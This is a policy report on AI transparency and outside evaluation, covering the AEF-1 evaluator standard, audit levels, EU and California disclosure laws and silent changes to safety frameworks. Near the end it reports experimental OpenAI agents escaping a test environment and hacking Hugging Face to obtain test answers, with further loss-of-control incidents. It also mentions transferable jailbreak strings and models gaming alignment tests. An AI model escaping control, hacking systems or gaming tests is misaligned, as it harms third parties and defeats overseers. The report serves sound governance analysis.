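She then tries the same e-mails on another company's model, and it misfiles 52 of the altered ones. Flaws often carry over between models. Researchers have found strings of text that break the safeguards of several companies' models, including models they had not used to design the attack. The manager could write to the second developer, but she can't know which other models share the fault or which businesses have built products on them. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues therefore proposed a coordination centre that would send a single report to the developers, the businesses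 using their models and the websites hosting them, with a common date for publication. This would be a practical response to homogenization, because the bank that uses the shop's model would hear about the fault without having to find it itself.

Such a centre needs funding, and companies would have to sort through many reports of little value. A standard form reduces this work because developers can set aside a report without evidence in seconds, but it doesn't oblige them to fix the flaws reported.

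### What AEF-1 demands of invited evaluators

Evaluators whom a company invites in can see more than uninvited testers can, but they depend on the company for access. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, wrote a standard for such work, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce were early adopters.

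SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published an account of how it applies each part.

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | It asks for a version close to the one the public will get and another without safety training or filters, and says in its report if the access was inadequate |
| Few conflicts of interest | It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of the tests, never on terms that depend on the results, and discloses the arrangement |
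| Freedom of analysis | It chooses the methods and writes its own public report; the developer sees a copy first, to identify confidential business information |
| Transparent methods and results | It lists the tests, tools, settings, model versions and length of access |
| Protection of sensitive information | To decide which details are too dangerous to publish, it uses a reference set called BioTIER, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both |

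SecureBio also guards against train-test overlap itself. It has some tasks that it never shares with anyone, and it compares a model's results on these with its results on the rest. It gives companies only summary scores, so that they can't work out which questions to train for. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes another arrangement, a pilot that the auditing institute AVERI ran with Google, in which the company could not see the evaluator's prompts.

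AEF-1's vaguest clause is the one on access, which requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this doesn't specify which kind of access a given test needs. For example, two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and the clause doesn't settle whether that was enough.

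Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers but learn little else about the model, which might be enough for a minor update. At the second, they get substantial background information and a limited view of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. At the third, they can examine its internal workings in full and retrain it, which suits a release that depends on the test result. Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss dangers, but granting it increases the number of people who could leak the company's secrets. Banks and drug companies already manage this risk with measures such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

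### How independent the evaluators are

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, described AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules as full of loopholes. The checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation works for the company or a direct competitor at the same time. It doesn't cover a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending offer, whereas the journal PNAS treats any interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it, and the answer to the checklist question was still "No". METR reported this in its own disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's evidence, but the checklist question would not have required it to.

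He also noted that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue as an assessor. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association's medical guideline panels are stricter, since members with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected by that tie.

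A longer list of questions would easily close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because an evaluator who upsets a company may not be invited back, a problem METR has openly acknowledged. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. None of the four had the right to approve the report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any could have dropped out without the public knowing, and METR didn't push back on every redaction. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and said its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions.

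Terms can vary a lot even between the same evaluator and company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, but Anthropic removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got much deeper access and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep information from helping other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose all this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

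By then the heads of several large AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from 18 September with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should have no significant commercial business with the companies and that their pay must not depend on their findings. They should be able to speak to the board and be protected against retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unwelcome result. Companies should have only a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security. The letter also asks for several evaluators at each company, which would make it harder for the company to remove one who raises complaints.

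The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and calls for a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. This deals more directly with the problem METR described, because evaluators can criticise a company more freely when the company neither chose nor pays them.

### Stating how much an audit can show

The shop can't judge a claim such as "independently assessed by outside experts" without knowing who the experts were and what the company let them see. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposed a short form that covers who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, what protected the process from interference, and whether anybody reviewed the result. The researchers found that most existing reports left out important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest and the type of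 access. An Audit Card contains much of what AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose, but an honestly completed card can also describe an audit that falls short of AEF-1.

Brundage and colleagues wanted to rate the strength of an audit using four AI Assurance Levels. They define an audit as outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit would cover models that only the company's staff use, and how the company makes decisions about safety.

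| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for advanced AI |
| 2 | They see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
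| 3 | They take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the best audits of early 2026 could therefore not rule out that a company had deceived its auditors about something important. The levels let readers see this limit, when they might otherwise assume that all audits are equally rigorous. Brundage and colleagues also wanted findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a company can alter a model soon after an audit. To keep auditors from favouring the companies they audit, they proposed waiting periods for people moving between companies and audit firms in either direction, and a body to audit the auditors.

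The danger is that companies will use an audit level merely as a mark of approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Whether that happens will depend largely on how auditors treat companies that are required to hire them, as large developers in Illinois will be from 2028.

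### Whether companies act on the findings

The best evidence on what happens after an outside evaluation comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, extracted 1,120 findings, and then narrowed these down.

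| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about advanced models | 1,120 |
| Bad news about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard by developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Of those 179, findings without one | 154 (86%) |

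A company counted as having responded only if it documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed the problem quietly, or announced a new safeguard without mentioning the finding, would therefore count as not having responded. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the newest findings. The 86% is thus an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, and the true figure could be much lower.

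It is still a poor result for a system that relies on outside evaluators to make models safer. A company that has fixed a fault has good reason to say so, and could do it in a sentence. If it says nothing, the evaluator can't check the fix and other developers can't copy it. Governments did little to make up for this. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following up, like those in food, drugs and aviation. A flaw-disclosure programme could provide part of this if the company had to record what it did about each report.

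### Is there anything to audit yet?

Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the discussion has put "the cart before the horse". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that an auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false, and that companies make few such claims about the risk that people lose control of AI. An auditor could test "Our monitor flags at least 95 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage", but not "We monitor our models carefully". Even with the more precise claim, nobody has a settled way of deciding whether the planted attempts resemble what a real model would do. Companies also report scores on alignment tests, but Cotra notes that training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

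She still wants evaluators involved, but she wants them to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could disagree, and readers could judge how good the evaluator was. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing.

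Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, argue that publication can't replace an auditor who has seen the private material, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports their point about confidentiality, since most of the best evidence could not be published. It also illustrates Cotra's worry, because readers had to trust METR's judgement about evidence they couldn't see.

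Five days after Cotra's essay, Apollo Research, another testing organisation, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This could partly answer her, since a company that expects an audit has a reason to write down claims that can be checked. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise recommends starting such assessments now, with detailed public reports at least quarterly on how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and on the models' alignment.

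Cotra seems right about the claims, but that is a reason to change what auditors do first rather than to wait. METR could disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold only because Anthropic had set one, and even then METR said only that it was "plausibly crossed". The first embedded work looks similar to the investigations Cotra asked for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewards a model for undermining its own safeguards, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning could tell. OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

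## Disclosure as a legal duty: the European Union and California

The European Union has required developers of advanced models to disclose certain information since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. Apollo's staff, by contrast, are working inside OpenAI because the company agreed to let them in. The two sets of rules differ mainly in their audience. Under the European rules, a company prepares most of its documentation for regulators and business customers, while in California it publishes a shorter report that anyone can read.

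### Which models the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of tasks it can do. That is hard to judge in borderline cases, so the European Commission added a test based on the amount of computation used in training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet this test, such as a large model that can only do one narrow job, and for models that don't.

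A common rule of thumb for language models gives a sense of the scale:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training text

BigScience's model BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, and its developers used about 366 billion tokens:

6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³

BLOOM is therefore at about four times the threshold. Heavier duties start at 10²⁵ operations, about 26 times what BLOOM used. Above that level, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can apply these duties to a model below 10²⁵ operations if it is unusually capable. The amount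 of computing used to train a model is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

The furniture shop would not legally become a developer by fine-tuning a model on its e-mails. The Commission sets the threshold at one-third of the computing used for the original training, and fine-tuning on a few thousand e-mails takes only a tiny fraction of that.

### Who reads the documentation

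A company covered by the Act prepares three sets of information.

| Reader | What the company provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) and national regulators | Design, training process, data, computing and energy use | On request |
| Companies building on the model | Intended tasks, technical requirements and the type and origin of the training data | Without being asked |
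| The public | A summary of the training data | When the model reaches the EU market |

The EU's code of practice covers the first two rows with a form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national regulators or companies building on the model. When the AI Office requests an item, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, companies that sign the code must keep old versions of the form for at least ten years, so a regulator could check what a company knew when it released a model.

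The public gets only the training-data summary. Companies fill in a European Commission template, listing their main datasets and describing their other sources in prose. For text taken from the web, most companies must name the top 10% of website domains by amount of content. A company that trained an image generator on LAION-5B would probably have to name the dataset. Such a disclosure would have shown the public which models the abuse images might have affected.

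Developers who release a model under a genuinely free licence, with its weights and design public, don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators and businesses unless the model poses systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office promised to work with companies that had signed the code instead of punishing incomplete compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), though many of them will be obsolete by then.

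By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has the same duties and must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

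### What California requires

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers far fewer models than the EU's rules. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold and about 260 times the number used to train BLOOM. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A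 system card can serve as the report if it includes all this information.

The furniture shop could therefore look up whether a model supports Polish, but the model's developer doesn't have to publish how often it misreads Polish complaints.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

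California's SB 53 was a compromise that came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025) announced that SB 53 would follow the group's "trust, but verify" approach. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lobbying by the technology industry then weakened the bill, which lost provisions on safety and legal liability.

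*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may act too late. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. Companies decide how to manage the risks and publish their reasons, and the state checks what they say. The report treats several basic questions as still open, such as how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

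New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the audit requirement in Illinois goes further than anything in SB 53.

A separate Californian law, AB 2013, governs training data and has no computing threshold. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, covering 12 kinds of information, for any system made available since January 2022. Developers must state, for example, who owns the data, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contain personal information. A dataset's creators would answer several of the same questions in a datasheet.

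### Which research proposals became law

Some researchers helped write the rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the transparency index, as vice-chair of the group responsible for the transparency chapter. The table compares what researchers asked for with what the laws require.

| Information | European Union | California |
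|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Public summary | Public summary (AB 2013) |
| Intended uses | Given to companies building on the model | Public report |
| Computing and energy used in training | Given to regulators on request | Not required |
| Tests for severe risks | Required for models with systemic risk, and mostly seen by regulators | Public summary from large developers |
| Pay and conditions of data workers | Not required | Not required |
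| Error rates for different groups of people | No general requirement | Not required |

The proposals about training data did best, and severe risks also got a lot of attention. The European documentation covers energy use, but companies don't have to tell the public anything about it, so the decline in environmental reporting that Reuel and colleagues measured could continue. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, wanted the European documentation to trace where data come from, including the human labour involved. Neither law requires companies to disclose what they pay the people who label their data.

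The last row is probably the biggest omission. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018 mainly so that developers would report which groups a model works poorly for. Eight years later, a developer can satisfy SB 53 without publishing any error rates by group. European developers have to describe how they looked for bias in their training data, but the description goes to regulators rather than the public, and it is not a test of the finished model.

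### Disputes over compliance

The first public dispute over SB 53 arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune reported in February 2026 that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

A more specific accusation followed in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes an analysis by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with safeguards to match. OpenAI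 then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview and then in full, and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers for these releases.

OpenAI published assessments under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. It told Fortune that the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements. This may be a reasonable answer for hacking, but the older framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned the missing tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of the assessments in its framework at release, so the Midas Project seems to have the better argument. No court seems to have ruled on the dispute.

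Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of the companies' frameworks that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less initially or changing the promise later.

### Changes that companies don't announce

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often companies change their safety frameworks without telling readers what changed. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and marked a change as material if it affected, for instance, what the commitment covered, when it applied or how binding it was.

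Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts "will" test every new model, then changes "will" to "may" in the next version. If the company says in its explanation that outside testing is now optional, it has announced the change. If it says only that it has updated its approach to outside testing, it has partly announced the change. If it doesn't mention outside testing, the change is silent.

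Eight of the revisions came with an explanation and contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. Zhu calculated two rates:

strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

The strict rate ranged from 48% for one of Google DeepMind's revisions to 86% for Microsoft's. xAI made the other four revisions and had published no explanation for any of them.

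In one case, Google DeepMind had set a danger threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version of the threshold refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its thresholds. A model that doubled the pace of research would clearly have met the old example, but it is unclear whether it would meet the new threshold.

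Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share would fall to about 48% if the 173 new commitments were included and all counted as improvements. By the strict measure, companies did not announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The main limitation is that Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. Versions of Anthropic's Claude did the first round and most of the checking, although Anthropic was one of the companies studied. Two other Claude models also classified a sample. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, but agreed 94% of the time on whether the company had mentioned it at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

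Both laws already cover revisions. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Companies that sign the European code's safety chapter must keep a changelog of how and why the framework changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. A general explanation can satisfy either rule. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. These are too few revisions to show that the law had any effect.

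Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Publishing a marked-up copy would achieve most of this with almost no effort, because software can produce one in seconds. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. Its explanation of that revision omitted 27 of them.

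### The Hugging Face attack and the suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

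OpenAI disclosed the attack, although SB 53 did not require it to. The state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because a loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The duty to publish a transparency report did not apply either, because it starts when a company releases a model, and these models were still in testing.

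In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and wanted developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. The proposal defined a serious incident fairly narrowly, as conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition might not cover a model that took over its own developer's systems.

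California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI had misled the public with assurances that its testing was secure and closely monitored.

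The suit's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53, and press reports of the filing mention no claim under SB 53. Although the suit does not rest on a duty to disclose, the state says that what OpenAI chose to tell people was misleading. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The complaint says that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

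OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that a company spokesman told the press OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the suit singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did, but those incidents have no bearing on whether OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions, as the suit alleges.

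The state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be small:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The amount could be much larger if the court counted every customer who received a misleading statement. The court order probably matters more, because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, which SB 53's reporting rules would not do.

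### What the federal government sees

Under the American executive order of June 2026, by contrast, companies voluntarily let the federal government examine their most advanced models before release, and agencies test the models' hacking ability in secret. Officials can learn things from using a model that they couldn't learn from any document, and they can raise a problem before the public is exposed to it. But the public learns little about the results, so the furniture shop can't tell whether officials found anything wrong with the model it uses, or even what they looked for.

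There is a clear reason to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but less reason to withhold basic facts such as which models the government examined and whether a company changed anything as a result.

Congress may also limit what the states can require. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it yet. If it passed as written, it could displace at least parts of SB 53, and how much information the public lost would depend on whether the federal rules included public reports.

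### The case against compulsory disclosure

Companies' main objection is that disclosure gives away trade secrets. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that its datasets are valuable because competitors don't know what is in them. The case has since gone to appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has joined a brief defending the law. The institute argues that basic facts about training data can help people identify copyright problems, bias and market concentration.

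xAI's argument is weak against a high-level summary, which doesn't reveal how a company mixed its datasets. A competitor gains very little from learning that a company's data include personal information, but the people concerned may care a great deal. The European rules offer another answer, which is to give the sensitive details only to regulators. This protects the secrets, but the public then has to rely on the AI Office to ask for the right documents and understand them.

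Copyright is a separate worry. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, urged Californian legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that he pointed to the company's growing cooperation with publishers, including a contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts help the organisations OpenAI wants to deal with, but a photographer or novelist without one still can't find out whether the company used their work.

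Critics also object to particular rules. Meta said the European code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, and the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is exaggerated, since Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only one chapter, but the prospect of heavier scrutiny does put pressure on companies that refuse.

The suit against OpenAI suggests another problem with voluntary disclosure. If a company can be sued over safety assurances it didn't have to give, its lawyers may advise it to give fewer. A legal duty to report the same facts would remove that option, and would also apply to competitors that had never disclosed anything.
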